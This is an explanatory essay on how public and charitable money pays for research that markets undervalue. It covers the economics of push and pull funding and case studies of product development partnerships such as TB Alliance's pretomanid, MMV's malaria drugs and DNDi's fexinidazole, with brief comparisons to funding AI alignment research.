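# Funding Safety-Critical Research Outside the Market, from Vaccines to AI Alignment

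## Why some research is worth more to society than to any buyer

Some research matters a great deal to society but earns its funders very little. Governments, charities and international agencies pay for part of it. Since the 1990s they have tried non-profit development partnerships, guaranteed purchases, prizes and subscription payments to support medicines that companies would not develop unaided. Much of the economics behind these arrangements comes from work on vaccines for poor countries, where the gap between what a product is worth to society and what anyone will pay for it is unusually easy to measure.

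Alignment research and public-interest frontier models may face a similar gap. Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. A frontier model is among the most capable AI models of its time, and a public-interest frontier model would be one that its owners build and govern for public benefit rather than profit. Customers already pay to use frontier models, but an alignment technique that prevents an accident mostly benefits people who never bought anything.

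### Four reasons buyers underpay

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the capacity to make three billion vaccine courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world over two years, or about $5,800 for each course of yearly capacity. Manufacturers were selling courses at $6 to $40. The researchers modelled how much harm vaccination would avert, assuming that the pandemic did $1 trillion of harm a month, double the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost output alone.

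The $5,800 is an average, and the first courses provide most of the benefit. Castillo and colleagues put the value of a further billion courses of capacity at $576 to $989 each, depending on how soon the factories opened. The $5,800 is also the value per unit of capacity. A production line that makes one course a year makes nearly two over the period they counted, so the value per course delivered is closer to $3,000. Even the lowest of these figures, $576, is fourteen times the highest price.

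The Center for Global Development, a think tank, lists four market failures in a 2026 article on funding innovation. Most neglected research suffers from several of them at once.

Research can benefit people who pay nothing for it. A vaccinated person, for example, is less likely to infect their neighbours. Countries can likewise benefit from research that other countries fund. In *Creating Markets for New Vaccines*, Kremer (2001) contrasted the United States, which is large enough to know that research will stop if it refuses to pay, with Uganda, which can reasonably assume that its refusal will make no difference. If every small country reasons like Uganda, a malaria vaccine will have no paying customers.

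Rivals can also copy an invention despite its patent. Kremer notes that a competitor can often get around a vaccine patent by altering the vaccine slightly. In many industries, brand loyalty still keeps customers with the first seller, but governments and international agencies buy most vaccines and have little brand loyalty. Stronger patents would help the inventor but hurt people who couldn't afford the product. When the hepatitis B vaccine was introduced at $30 a dose, developing countries made little use of it.

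Large buyers create a subtler difficulty, which economists call the hold-up problem. Before a vaccine exists, a government wants companies to spend heavily on research and factories, so it has every reason to promise a good price. Once the vaccine exists, the companies have already spent that money, another dose costs little to make, and a fixed health budget protects more people if the price is low. The government therefore bargains for a price that covers manufacturing but not research. Kremer argues that even a public-spirited government is tempted to do this. It also has the power to do so, as the main purchaser, the regulator and the authority over patents. Companies expect this and invest less, or not at all. Barder, Kremer and Williams (2006), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe the buyer's incentives as time-inconsistent, because what the buyer wants changes once the investment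 has been made.

The buyer would be better off if it could bind itself. Clancy, Esche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* that a vague promise is not enough, because a buyer can always say that the product fell short of a loosely worded target, and a court may struggle to decide otherwise.

Political pressure can hold prices down even where no single buyer dominates, and it is strongest in a crisis. In October 2001, after someone posted anthrax to American offices, the US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said he would ask Congress for power to waive Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro unless the company cut its price. Bayer then sold the government 100 million tablets at 95 cents each, about half the usual price, RFE/RL reported. Any company considering a drug for the next rare emergency now had reason to fear the same treatment. Such pressure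 can hurt poor countries too. Kremer describes a Congressional hearing where a senator asked a vaccine maker to justify charging the United States nearly three times what it charged foreign countries. American manufacturers then stopped bidding to supply UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency.

Companies neglect malaria partly because people with malaria are poor, but poverty does not explain all of the neglect. Of 1,233 drugs licensed worldwide between 1975 and 1997, commercial firms had developed only four specifically for tropical diseases in humans, and Barder and colleagues concede that poverty is technically not a market failure. But Kremer valued a hypothetical malaria vaccine by a standard meant for poor countries, $100 per disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The accepted figure in American medicine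 is $50,000 to $100,000 for a year of life. Kremer assumed that the vaccine would be 80% effective and reach about 42 million young children and pregnant women a year, saving 17.6 million DALYs. It would have been good value at $41 a person, but judging by history, its developer would be lucky to get $2. Kremer calls the estimate crude, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of twenty to close the gap between the vaccine's value and its likely price.

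### Push and pull funding

A funder who wants to close the gap can pay for research effort or for results. Push funding, usually a grant, pays for effort whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding, such as a prize, is money that a funder promises in advance and pays only for a verified result. In Statecraft's interview *How to Shape a Market*, Snyder observes that the ordinary market is the most familiar kind of pull, since someone who builds a much better car battery earns a lot, but only once it works.

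If research fails to produce a vaccine, the funder loses its grant under push funding, whereas under pull funding the developer and its investors bear the loss and the funder keeps its money. Under pull funding, the developer also risks the funder finding a way to avoid paying even if the vaccine works, which is the hold-up problem again.

Moving the risk to the developer is useful because scientists usually know more than funders about their own chances of success and have a motive to exaggerate them. An applicant who exaggerates may win a grant, whereas a company pursuing a prize wastes its own money if it overestimates its chances. Kremer adds that a private firm is more likely to shut down a project when the results disappoint.

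Push funding also has advantages, especially in the early stages of research. Grant-funded scientists want to publish quickly, which speeds up basic research, while people competing for a large reward have reason to keep their findings secret. Pull funding also requires someone to define success in advance. Clancy and colleagues give the example of AI, where a policymaker may know that systems pose safety risks but be unable to specify what a verifiably safe system would look like or how to test for one.

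A guaranteed market also doesn't ensure that the necessary science gets done. A 2007 US law required fuel suppliers to blend in rising volumes of biofuel. Corn ethanol, which producers already knew how to make, met its targets through 2022. Cellulosic ethanol, made from the fibrous parts of plants, still needed scientific and engineering advances, and it fell so far short that the regulator repeatedly lowered the requirement. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes pull funding, such as a guaranteed market, as a supplement to push funding, not a replacement.

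### What it costs to wait for the money

Under pull funding somebody has to finance the work until the reward arrives, and this is where expensive research gets into trouble. Suppose a project costs $100 million now and pays out in eight years. At a yearly interest rate *r*, the payout in millions of dollars must be at least

$$100 \times (1+r)^8$$

Spending $100 million on research and waiting eight years to be repaid costs a government that borrows at 3% about $127 million, including financing. The same research costs a company whose investors expect 12% about $248 million, or $121 million more. Over two years the gap would be much smaller, with totals of $106 million and $125 million. So a team that needs a couple of years of salaries can wait for a prize fairly cheaply, while one that must first pay for a factory or a large clinical trial cannot.

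If the project has an even chance of failure, the reward has to double, to about $495 million, because successful projects must cover the cost of failed ones. At the same odds, a funder using grants would expect to spend $200 million on two attempts for each success, which at 3% comes to about $253 million by year eight. On these assumptions, pull funding is cheaper only if it roughly doubles the chance of success. It could do so by attracting better teams or making them work harder, but that is a large effect to expect from an incentive.

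The two rates are realistic. *COVID-19 vaccination in Sindh Province, Pakistan*, a cost-effectiveness study, uses 3%, in line with World Health Organization guidelines. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) reports estimates of 8.1% to 14.5% for the drug industry's inflation-adjusted cost of capital, and uses 11%. It puts the average cash cost of a new drug at $172.7 million, which rises to $515.8 million when failed drugs are included and to $879.3 million when the cost of capital is added.

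Companies may demand even higher returns. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment*, collected the rates of return that about 3,000 firms mentioned on calls with analysts, and found that firms require projects to return, on average, 3 percentage points more than their cost of capital. At a 15% rate, the $100 million project must return $306 million.

Some of the government's advantage is a matter of accounting, since lenders charge it low interest partly because taxpayers cover its losses. But the advantage still affects who takes part. Clancy and colleagues warn that a small company or university laboratory with the most promising idea may be unable to raise the money to compete, so a prize can make each entrant try harder but lower the overall chance that anyone succeeds.

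### How commercial money bends research

Companies fund much medical research generously, and the concern there is that their money may bias the results. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* describes a well-established "funding effect" across many fields, in which industry-sponsored studies more often reach conclusions that suit the sponsor, regardless of the quality of their methods. Sponsors can influence research at several points.

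The gap between social and commercial value first affects which questions companies choose to research. A drug can earn more than a vaccine against the same disease, for reasons unrelated to which does more good. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, ten are certain to catch a disease, 90 have a one-in-ten chance, and each would pay $100 to avoid it. A vaccine maker can charge $100 and sell to ten people, or charge $10 and sell to everyone, and earns $1,000 either way. A company with a cure can wait until people fall ill, when it expects to sell to 19 patients at $100 each, for $1,900. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Strengthening Incentives for Vaccine Development* gives HIV in the United States as a real case, because a small high-risk group accounted for so much of a vaccine's value. It is less clear how much company money also shifts the questions that universities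 study, and *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites studies on both sides.

Sponsors can also choose an easy test. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own products, or a different dose of the same drug. Placebo comparisons are often legitimate, so the count alone does not prove bias, but doctors seldom learned from these trials whether a rival's drug worked better.

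The same review also reports that published accounts of company trials can depart from the original protocols, citing, among other evidence, Vedula and colleagues' examination of internal company documents on gabapentin, an epilepsy drug. A reader who sees only the journal article cannot detect these changes. Sponsors can also leave an unwelcome study unpublished.

Companies have less reason to deliver quickly when a contract doesn't pay for speed. A company with an order for 100 million vaccine courses at $20 each receives $2 billion whether it builds a plant that fills the order in one year or a smaller, cheaper plant that takes four. Castillo and colleagues point out that the smaller plant is in its commercial interest. But in a pandemic, speed matters greatly to society. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*,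 estimate that building factories during clinical trials, instead of waiting three months for the results, was worth about $3 trillion to the world.

Under a patent, the inventor's reward and the public's access both depend on the same price, and a price high enough to reward the inventor can be far too high for many buyers. Moderna asked the South African government for $42 a dose for its COVID-19 vaccine, four times Pfizer's offer, and South Africa never bought any, according to *Political Prioritization of Access to Medicines and Right to Health*. That price was low compared with a social value of thousands of dollars a course, but too high for a health ministry with a fixed budget and a cheaper offer. Barder and colleagues give an example from before the pandemic, the vaccine against Hib, a bacterium that causes meningitis. As much as fourteen years after the United States and Europe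 introduced it, fewer than one in ten infants in the 75 poorest countries routinely received it.

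## How a product development partnership works

A product development partnership (PDP) is a non-profit that uses public and charitable money to run a portfolio of drug, vaccine or diagnostic projects with companies and universities. Because this money pays for the research before the product is sold, the inventor's reward does not depend on the price that patients pay. That price has to cover only production and distribution, plus enough profit to keep a manufacturer interested.

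At least 17 PDPs started between 1996 and 2003, according to PATH's *Keeping the Promise*, in which a coalition of PDPs describes its own methods. Most focus on one disease or a small group of diseases. Donors still bear the risk of failure, as with any push funding, but a PDP can spread that risk across many projects and drop the weak ones before they become expensive.

### From donors to a manufacturer

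Katsuno (2024), in *Strategies towards ending the burden of neglected infectious diseases*, describes PDPs as intermediaries that pool money, mostly from governments and foundations, and pass it on to companies and academic researchers. They need steady funding for years. Terry, Yamey and colleagues (2018), in *Funding global health product R&D*, estimate that even a relatively simple new drug takes nearly 11 years on average to go from preclinical testing to the end of its last trials. A donor who renews support one year at a time can leave a trial unfinished after patients have enrolled.

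Before choosing what to work on, the partnership writes a target product profile, a list of the properties a product must have to be useful. For a malaria drug, the profile might require a tablet that small children can swallow, a course of three days or less, a shelf life of two years in a hot storeroom and a maximum cost per course. PATH lists low production costs, manageable dosing and stability without refrigeration among the properties that PDPs look for. A drug that does well in a trial can still be useless to a rural clinic if it requires a drip and a refrigerator. Writing the list first also makes it harder for scientists to lower the standard to suit a compound they favor.

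The partnership then looks for compounds, and companies hold most of the promising ones. It can license a compound that a company has partly developed, or screen a company's library by testing thousands of stored compounds against the parasite or bacterium. *Non-commercial pharmaceutical R&D* (Vieira, Kimmitt and Moon, 2021) reports that companies often provide access to these libraries, technical expertise and products for use in trials. In these in-kind contributions, companies give staff time, materials or data instead of cash. Negotiating for them can be slow, and the study's interviewees gave this as one reason non-commercial projects may take longer than commercial ones.

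Companies expect little or no profit from such projects, but helping also costs them little. A compound shelved because its likely patients are poor earns the company nothing, and lending a few chemists costs far less than running a trial. In return, the company gains goodwill from governments that regulate and buy its other products. This is evidently not enough for many companies. Katsuno, whose study draws on interviews with PDP representatives, funders and policymakers, lists insufficient incentives for companies among the model's main problems.

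The company may also get a product to sell. It usually keeps the rights in rich countries, while the partnership takes the rights in poor ones. The rich-country rights can be valuable. *Orchestrating faster access to products of non-profit R&D* (Moon, Vieira and Large, 2025) reports that when Johnson & Johnson's tuberculosis drug bedaquiline came out, a six-month course cost $900 in low-income countries, $3,000 in middle-income countries and $30,000 in high-income countries. Donors lose little by giving up these rights, because they are paying to reach patients elsewhere. But the rights do little to attract companies to diseases such as sleeping sickness, which hardly ever occurs in rich countries.

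A PDP can also bring competitors together. Patients with tuberculosis or malaria take several drugs at once, and the best combination may include drugs from rival companies. These companies rarely let anyone test their unfinished products side by side. TB Alliance, a PDP for tuberculosis drugs, runs a programme with Johns Hopkins University that carries out such tests.

At set points, usually between stages of testing, a committee of outside scientists compares each project with the profile and recommends whether to continue. The partnership's own staff may be reluctant to stop a project, since they may have spent years on the compound and know that an empty pipeline won't impress donors. Reluctance to stop projects came up in Vieira and colleagues' interviews, where some interviewees thought that an organisation should "fail early and fail fast", and that a very low failure rate may mean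 it is taking too few risks. Stage-by-stage review also limits the damage when applicants exaggerate their chances, because they win funding only for the next stage.

Contractors, hospitals and universities do most of a PDP's laboratory and clinical work, while the PDP's staff plan and supervise it. The PDP therefore has few laboratories of its own to keep busy when it drops a project.

If a product succeeds, the partnership licenses it to one or more manufacturers. The licence can specify where each manufacturer may sell, what quality standards it must meet, where it must register the product first and how much it may charge. The partnership has the most bargaining power before it signs, because a manufacturer that becomes the only approved supplier is hard to replace.

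### What the failures cost

Terry and colleagues built a spreadsheet model, called Portfolio-to-Impact, to estimate what a set of projects will cost and how many products it will yield. They took costs from an industry sourcebook and success rates from records of more than 25,000 candidate products, then checked both in interviews. The first two columns of numbers below come from their figures for a "simple" new drug, meaning one that works in a way already validated by other drugs. The other two columns are calculated from the first two.

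| Stage | Cost per project | Chance of passing | Projects needed per success | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical (laboratory and animals) | $5.0m | 65.0% | 9.6 | $48.1m |
| Phase 1 (safety in a few people) | $2.2m | 59.7% | 6.2 | $13.7m |
| Phase 2 (dose and first signs of benefit) | $5.8m | 38.8% | 3.7 | $21.6m |
| Phase 3 (large trials) | $32.8m | 69.1% | 1.4 | $47.5m |

If *c* is the cost of each stage and *p* the chance of passing it, the expected cost of one success is

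$$\frac{c_1}{p_1p_2p_3p_4}+\frac{c_2}{p_2p_3p_4}+\frac{c_3}{p_3p_4}+\frac{c_4}{p_4}$$

This comes to about $131 million, of which $46 million goes on the successful drug and the other 65% on drugs that fail. A "complex" drug has a new target in a disease that scientists do not yet understand well. For each success with such drugs, a partnership would need to start 40 candidates and spend about $734 million, 92% of it on failures.

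A stop-or-go committee can save a lot of money. Suppose the committee stopped no drugs after phase 2, and every drug it should have stopped failed in phase 3. The partnership would then pay for 3.7 large trials per success instead of 1.4, and the cost of a simple drug would rise from $131 million to $206 million.

The calculation also explains why donors pool their money. A single simple candidate has about a 10% chance of success, so a donor who backs only one will probably get nothing. If candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is one in three with ten candidates and one in nine with twenty.

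The $131 million excludes costs such as basic research, developing a manufacturing process, registration fees and safety monitoring after approval. Partly for this reason, it is only about a quarter of the $515.8 million that Sertkaya and colleagues estimate for a commercial drug, including failures. It also excludes the cost of capital. Donors could have used the money for something else during development, although PATH argues that this cost does not apply to PDPs because donors pay up front. With Terry and colleagues' stage lengths, $131 million grows to about $156 million by the end of phase 3 at a government's rate of 3%, and to $253 million at a drug company's rate of 11%.

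Vieira and colleagues tried to check whether real non-profit projects match the model. Of the 48 organisations they contacted, 13 took part. A simple drug that passed through every stage cost these organisations about $52 million, close to the model's $46 million, but that total is based on only two to four data points per stage. The researchers could not gather enough data on failure rates to compare them with the model's, which is a serious gap because the failure rate largely determines the cost of a success. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), another PDP, puts its cost per new drug at €60 million to €190 million with failures included, but it used industry averages to account for the failures.

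Small changes late in the process matter because they affect how many successes the earlier spending produces. In *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases*, Young, Bekele and colleagues (2020) revised the model and cut the phase 3 success rate for tuberculosis drugs to 50%. Using that rate in the example raises the cost per success from $131 million to $181 million.

### Pretomanid, from licence to price cut

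In 2002 TB Alliance licensed pretomanid, a compound from the biotech company PathoGenesis, and regulators approved it 17 years later. *Orchestrating faster access to products of non-profit R&D* (Moon, Vieira and Large, 2026) traces what happened between licensing and approval, and afterwards. TB Alliance helped pay for the study and suggested 15 of its 21 interviewees, so the study's dates and prices are more reliable than its praise for TB Alliance.

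TB Alliance developed pretomanid in combination with two other drugs, bedaquiline and linezolid. If it had tested pretomanid alone, doctors would have needed further trials to learn what to prescribe with it. The main trial, Nix-TB, enrolled 109 people at three sites in South Africa from 2015 to 2017. It focused on extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, for which existing treatment took 18 months or more and cured about 20% of patients. The new combination took six months, and 90% of participants had a favourable outcome six months after finishing it. Many had side effects, which the investigators attributed to the high dose of linezolid.

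Every participant received the new drugs because there was no standard treatment for comparison, and the investigators doubted it would be ethical to give anyone the existing drugs, which so often failed. A jump from 20% to 90% is too large for the lack of a control group to explain. But a trial of 109 people in one country could not show how common the side effects would be elsewhere, or how well the drugs would work against less resistant forms of the disease.

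The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the combination in August 2019. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO), whose advice most poor countries follow, recommended it only for use under research conditions. TB Alliance's ZeNix trial, with 181 people in four countries, then found that lower doses of linezolid caused fewer side effects and kept the cure rate high. Another trial, TB-PRACTECAL, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) with 552 people in three countries, found that the combination worked better than standard treatment. After these trials, WHO recommended the combination in 2022 for routine use in almost everyone with drug-resistant tuberculosis, usually with a fourth drug, moxifloxacin.

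TB Alliance had gone to the FDA first because the agency's approval would let countries buy the drug with international aid. The FDA also accepts smaller trials for diseases that are rare in the United States. This flexibility helped TB Alliance win approval quickly but left WHO with too little evidence. Moon and colleagues think that a larger randomised trial in several countries could have shortened the wait for WHO's full recommendation, though it would have cost more and might have delayed approval.

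TB Alliance has no factories, so it licensed five manufacturers, starting with Mylan (now part of Viatris) in April 2019, followed by Macleods, Hongqi, Lupin and Remington. The licences are non-exclusive in most poor and middle-income countries. Moon and colleagues report that Mylan also received exclusive rights in high-income countries and some middle-income ones, although TB Alliance describes all five licences as non-exclusive. The licences required manufacturers to obtain approval from WHO or a strict national regulator, and to register the drug early in countries with many cases. TB Alliance has kept the full terms secret, including any royalties. The Medicines Patent Pool, which negotiates similar licences for other medicines, publishes all of its licences.

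Mylan's launch price for poorer countries was $364 for a six-month course, which brought the whole combination to $1,040. MSF's *New lifesaving TB drug pretomanid priced too high* (2019) pointed out that four governments had helped to fund the drug, and called for a complete treatment to cost no more than $500. It also cited an estimate that manufacturers could make pretomanid and sell it at a profit for $0.36 to $1.14 a day, or about $66 to $207 a course.

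TB Alliance's *Accelerating Access through Product Development Partnerships* defends pretomanid's price of $364 a course by arguing that it was 60% to 80% below the launch prices of bedaquiline and delamanid, the two previous new tuberculosis drugs, and that the market was tiny. The first argument is weak, because a drug that donors paid to develop ought to be cheaper than drugs whose owners want to recover their research costs. The second is more persuasive. Campaigners had also used an estimate of $246 a course, but it assumed sales of more than 108,000 courses a year, and in 2019 only about 12,000 people worldwide were on treatment for the forms of tuberculosis that the approval covered. Cutting pretomanid's price alone could not have met MSF's target either, because the other two drugs in the regimen already cost $548. But as long as the licence stays secret, outsiders can't tell how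 much of the $364 went on production and how much on royalties or profit.

The price fell in December 2022, when new WHO guidelines were about to enlarge the market. MedAccess, a global health finance organisation, gave Viatris a volume guarantee, and Viatris agreed to charge no more than $240 a course in over 130 countries. A volume guarantee protects a manufacturer that cuts its price in the hope of selling more. If MedAccess had guaranteed sales of 50,000 courses, for example, and buyers had ordered only 40,000, it would have had to cover the shortfall of 10,000, worth $2.4 million at the new price. If buyers had ordered 50,000 or more, it would have paid nothing. A guarantor can therefore bring down prices at little expense, as long as it doesn't overestimate demand.

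MedAccess' *Treatment for drug-resistant TB* credits the agreement with 46,200 additional patients successfully treated and $20.4 million saved by the end of 2025. The savings estimate is more credible than the patient estimate, because WHO recommended the combination for routine use in the same month as the agreement, and many countries would probably have switched even at the old price.

TB Alliance had intended competition between manufacturers to keep the price down, but competition came slowly. Macleods signed its licence in October 2019 but did not get WHO approval until October 2024. Until then, Viatris was in effect the only supplier for countries buying with aid money. The price was $224 by that October and fell to $169 when Lupin's version became available in 2025, according to Stop TB Partnership's *Global Drug Facility Announces Another Big Price Drop*. In a statement carried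 in allAfrica's *Price of Key DR-TB Medicine Drops 25%* (2025), TB Alliance credited its policy of licensing several manufacturers. But $124 of the $195 fall since launch came with the guarantee, while Viatris still had no real competitor. The prospect of rivals may have made Viatris more willing to agree, but the licences alone had not lowered the price in three years.

The whole combination cost about $310 by 2025, well below MSF's target. Most of the drop in price came from the other drugs, especially bedaquiline, which Johnson & Johnson made cheaper after the drug's main patent expired in 2023.

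Even a cheap, effective drug needs somebody to introduce it. TB Alliance ran studies in seven countries to show health ministries that the combination worked in ordinary clinics, and built a free online tool to estimate how much each country would save by switching. It paid for some of the earlier work out of general donations, although its donors had expected it to concentrate on research. It raised new money from South Korea and Australia for larger projects. In 2024 countries bought enough of the combination for about 109,000 people, two-thirds of everyone treated for drug-resistant tuberculosis that year. Moon and colleagues warn that other PDPs may find this harder to repeat, because donors increasingly tie their grants to particular research projects.

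## What product development partnerships have delivered and where they have failed

Pretomanid is one of 79 new drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests that PDPs say they have delivered since 2010. By their count, these products have reached 2.4 billion people. The PDPs' coalition, Keeping the Promise, promotes the 2.4 billion figure to donors, and GARDP (2026), a PDP for antibiotics, repeated both figures in June.

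Outsiders cannot easily check how many people the products have reached. *Evaluation PDP III Fund 2015-2021* (Spit, van der Meer and colleagues, 2021) notes that commercial partners sell the products and keep the sales data confidential. The figure of 2.4 billion people dates from 2021 or earlier, and the PDPs have not raised it since, although patients have kept taking the drugs. Much of the total probably comes from malaria, since Medicines for Malaria Venture (MMV), a PDP founded in 1999, puts its own reach at 1.48 billion people. DNDi's sleeping sickness drug, fexinidazole, reached 134 people in 2020. They were more than a fifth of everyone diagnosed with the disease that year, and no company could make money from so few patients.

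Spit and colleagues evaluated grants of about €100 million that the Dutch foreign ministry gave to six PDPs between 2015 and 2021. Over that period, 30 of the PDPs' products advanced by at least one stage of development and 12 reached the market. Five of the 12 were diagnostic tests, including two for COVID-19, and another two were the adult and child versions of one malaria drug. The ministry had also hoped to attract private money, but the evaluators found no increase in company investment in the PDPs' work.

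The evaluators had about five weeks to collect data and relied on the ministry and the PDPs to help them find documents and interviewees. They also could not establish what would have happened without the funding. They doubted that other donors would have replaced the Dutch money, since none had stepped in when Britain and the Gates Foundation cut theirs. They therefore suggested that the Netherlands might claim 5% to 6% of the results, in line with its share of the PDPs' spending. That share amounts to about two-thirds of a marketed product for €100 million, or roughly €150 million per product, including the cost of failures and unfinished work.

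### What the malaria drugs returned

*Measuring the impact of global research and development investment* (Christen, Audibert and colleagues, 2026) estimates what donors' money achieved at MMV. Audibert works for MMV, which supplied the funding and sales data, and another author works for the British foreign ministry, which funds MMV. The paper's code is public, and readers can test the main assumptions.

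The researchers counted as costs all the money MMV received from 2000 to 2023, which came to $2.3 billion at 2023 prices and covered failed drugs as well as successful ones. They estimated the benefits from manufacturers' sales, minus waste and misuse, and compared each drug with what patients would probably have had instead. For injectable artesunate, a treatment for severe malaria, the alternative was intravenous quinine. The researchers assumed that 10% of children on quinine die and that artesunate cuts deaths by 24%, which saves 24 children in every 1,000 treated. They also assumed that clinics waste 5% of the treatments and use 68% of the rest properly, so they counted 15 or 16 deaths averted for every 1,000 treatments sold for children.

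Across all of MMV's drugs, they estimated that 1.6 million deaths and 87 million DALYs had been averted by the end of 2023. To put a money value on these, they started from what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of death and scaled it down for poorer countries. The usual formula is

$$V_{\text{country}} = V_{\text{US}}\times\left(\frac{\text{income}_{\text{country}}}{\text{income}_{\text{US}}}\right)^{e}$$

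where *V* is the value of averting one death and *e*, the income elasticity, sets how quickly that value falls with income. The researchers used 1.2. If the American value is $10 million, a country with a fiftieth of American income gets about $91,000.

On these assumptions, each dollar spent on research and delivery produced $13 of health benefits, a benefit-cost ratio of 13. The internal rate of return, the discount rate at which the benefits would equal the costs, was 52% a year.

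Christen and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 12.92 to 13.06 for the benefit-cost ratio, but this reflects only uncertainty about the costs of treatment and delivery. The choice of elasticity affects the ratio far more. At 1.5, a more cautious value that economists also use, averting a death in the example above is worth only $28,000, the ratio falls to 3.8, and the rate of return falls to 34%.

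The paper's summary also understates the cost of delivery by giving it as $785 million, which is the average for a single year. The yearly figures add up to $18.8 billion. The paper's ratio of 13 does seem to include the full cost, because discounting the yearly figures at 3% gives a ratio of about 11, which is reasonably close.

Crediting MMV with all of the benefits was more debatable, because companies, universities and other funders helped to develop the drugs. Crediting it with half the benefits, while still charging it the full cost of delivery, would cut the more cautious ratio from 3.8 to 1.9. So the money was probably well spent, but the figure of 13 deserves little weight.

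Donors also had to be patient. They had given MMV more than $1 billion by the end of 2011, and the model includes no averted deaths before 2012.

### Whether PDPs are cheaper than companies

Keeping the Promise's *PDPs Develop Cost-Effective Medical Innovations with High Returns on Investment* (2023) compares DNDi's cost for a drug with a new active ingredient, €60 million to €190 million (roughly $70 million to $215 million), with an industry average of €1.2 billion (roughly $1.4 billion). Spit and colleagues also concluded that PDPs are cheaper, but they relied on DNDi's own estimates and compared them with an industry figure of $2.5 billion.

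DNDi's range is an estimate for new drugs in general. Fexinidazole itself cost DNDi €55 million, or $62.5 million according to Medical Xpress (2018). Neau, Hänel and colleagues (2020), all of whom worked for Sanofi or DNDi, report in *Innovative Partnerships for the Elimination of Human African Trypanosomiasis* that Sanofi, DNDi's industrial partner, spent another €13 million. They did not put a value on other donated help.

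DNDi also began with decades-old research that it had not paid for. Chemists at Hoechst, a German company that is now part of Sanofi, had made fexinidazole while looking for drugs against parasites. It showed promise in infected mice, but Hoechst abandoned the project in the 1980s. Hänel, who had worked on the compound as a student, searched the company's archives and found instructions for making it, safety data and a few milligrams of the compound. DNDi and its partners began testing about 700 related compounds in 2005, chose fexinidazole by early 2007 and started human trials in 2009. *Fexinidazole*, a paper on this early work by the drug's developers, calls the approach a "significant shortcut" compared with discovering a drug from scratch.

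Fexinidazole suited its patients well because it is a ten-day course of tablets, whereas the existing treatment for advanced sleeping sickness required a hospital stay, trained nurses and 9 kilograms of supplies per patient. In the main trial, fexinidazole succeeded in 91.2% of patients and the older treatment in 97.6%, a difference within the 13 percentage points that the investigators had decided in advance to accept. Among patients with the most advanced disease, the gap was wider, at 86.9% against 98.7%, and WHO does not recommend fexinidazole as the first choice for them.

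The published cost figures leave out different things:

| Estimate | Amount | Failed drugs | Cost of capital | Gifts in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fexinidazole, DNDi and Sanofi | €68m | Left out | Left out | Sanofi's spending only |
| Any new drug, DNDi | €60m–€190m | Included at average rates | Left out | Left out |
| Industry figure in Keeping the Promise | €1.2bn | Included | Apparently left out | Does not apply |
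| Industry figure in Spit and colleagues | $2.5bn | Included | Included | Does not apply |
| Commercial drug, Sertkaya and colleagues | $516m | Included | Left out | Does not apply |

The $2.5 billion estimate is a poor comparison because it includes the cost of capital, which DNDi's figures leave out. Health Policy Watch makes this point about a similar industry estimate and adds that DNDi works on only a few infectious diseases.

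A fairer comparison adds gifts in kind to DNDi's range. DNDi's *Transparency of R&D costs* puts these at 12.5% of its spending on average, which brings the total to about $77 million to $243 million. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate $516 million for a commercial drug, or two to seven times as much, whereas the coalition's figures imply six to twenty times.

The choice of projects may explain much of even this smaller gap, because trials of drugs for acute infections can be much smaller and shorter than trials of heart drugs. DNDi's own record is still too short to replace the average failure rates in its estimate. By 2021, it had developed 23 new chemical entities, of which only fexinidazole had become a marketed drug, though others were still in trials.

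Counting treatments based on older drugs can also distort the comparison. Scientific American's *Busting the Billion-Dollar Myth* compared six DNDi treatments, developed as part of a $290 million programme, with a single company drug that cost four times as much. But those six were combinations or new versions of existing drugs, which DNDi says it can develop for €4 million to €32 million each. PDPs probably are cheaper than companies, partly because they can finish work that others paid to start. A funder in a field without such unfinished work should expect to pay more.

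### Three disappointments

The International AIDS Vaccine Initiative (IAVI) has been trying to develop an HIV vaccine since 1996, and there still isn't one. Spit and colleagues report that 29 candidates had entered clinical trials in 11 countries by 2021. At the Portfolio-to-Impact model's success rates for simple drugs, each candidate entering phase 1 would have a 16% chance of getting through phase 3. The chance that 29 independent candidates would all fail at those rates is less than 1%.

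HIV vaccine candidates, unlike many drug candidates, tend to depend on the same missing knowledge, so adding more of them to a portfolio does little to spread the risk. Scientists can learn what a successful immune response to measles looks like by studying people who recover, but almost nobody clears HIV naturally. The virus also mutates so quickly that antibodies against one strain often don't work against the next.

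Better management would probably not have solved this. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stopped a large HIV vaccine trial in South Africa in 2020, and Johnson & Johnson ended two others in 2021 and 2023, all because the vaccines did not work. IAVI still did useful research with its donors' money. It built a network of clinical research centres in Africa and India, and in an early trial it ran with Scripps Research, an experimental vaccine started a process that may lead the body to make antibodies against many strains of HIV. This work may eventually lead to a vaccine, but a donor who judged IAVI by its products would have stopped funding it long ago.

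Scientists also lacked basic knowledge about immunity to tuberculosis. Aeras, a PDP for tuberculosis vaccines, sponsored a trial of the vaccine MVA85A in 2,797 South African infants. Its developers at Oxford University hoped it would strengthen the protection from BCG, the existing vaccine. Results published in 2013 showed 32 cases of tuberculosis among infants who received MVA85A and 39 among those who did not. The estimated efficacy was 17%, but the confidence interval ran from minus 32% to 48%, so the vaccine may have given no protection.

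The tuberculosis vaccine candidate MVA85A had produced immune responses in earlier studies. But nobody knew which responses protect people from the disease, so Aeras needed a trial with thousands of infants to find out whether the vaccine worked.

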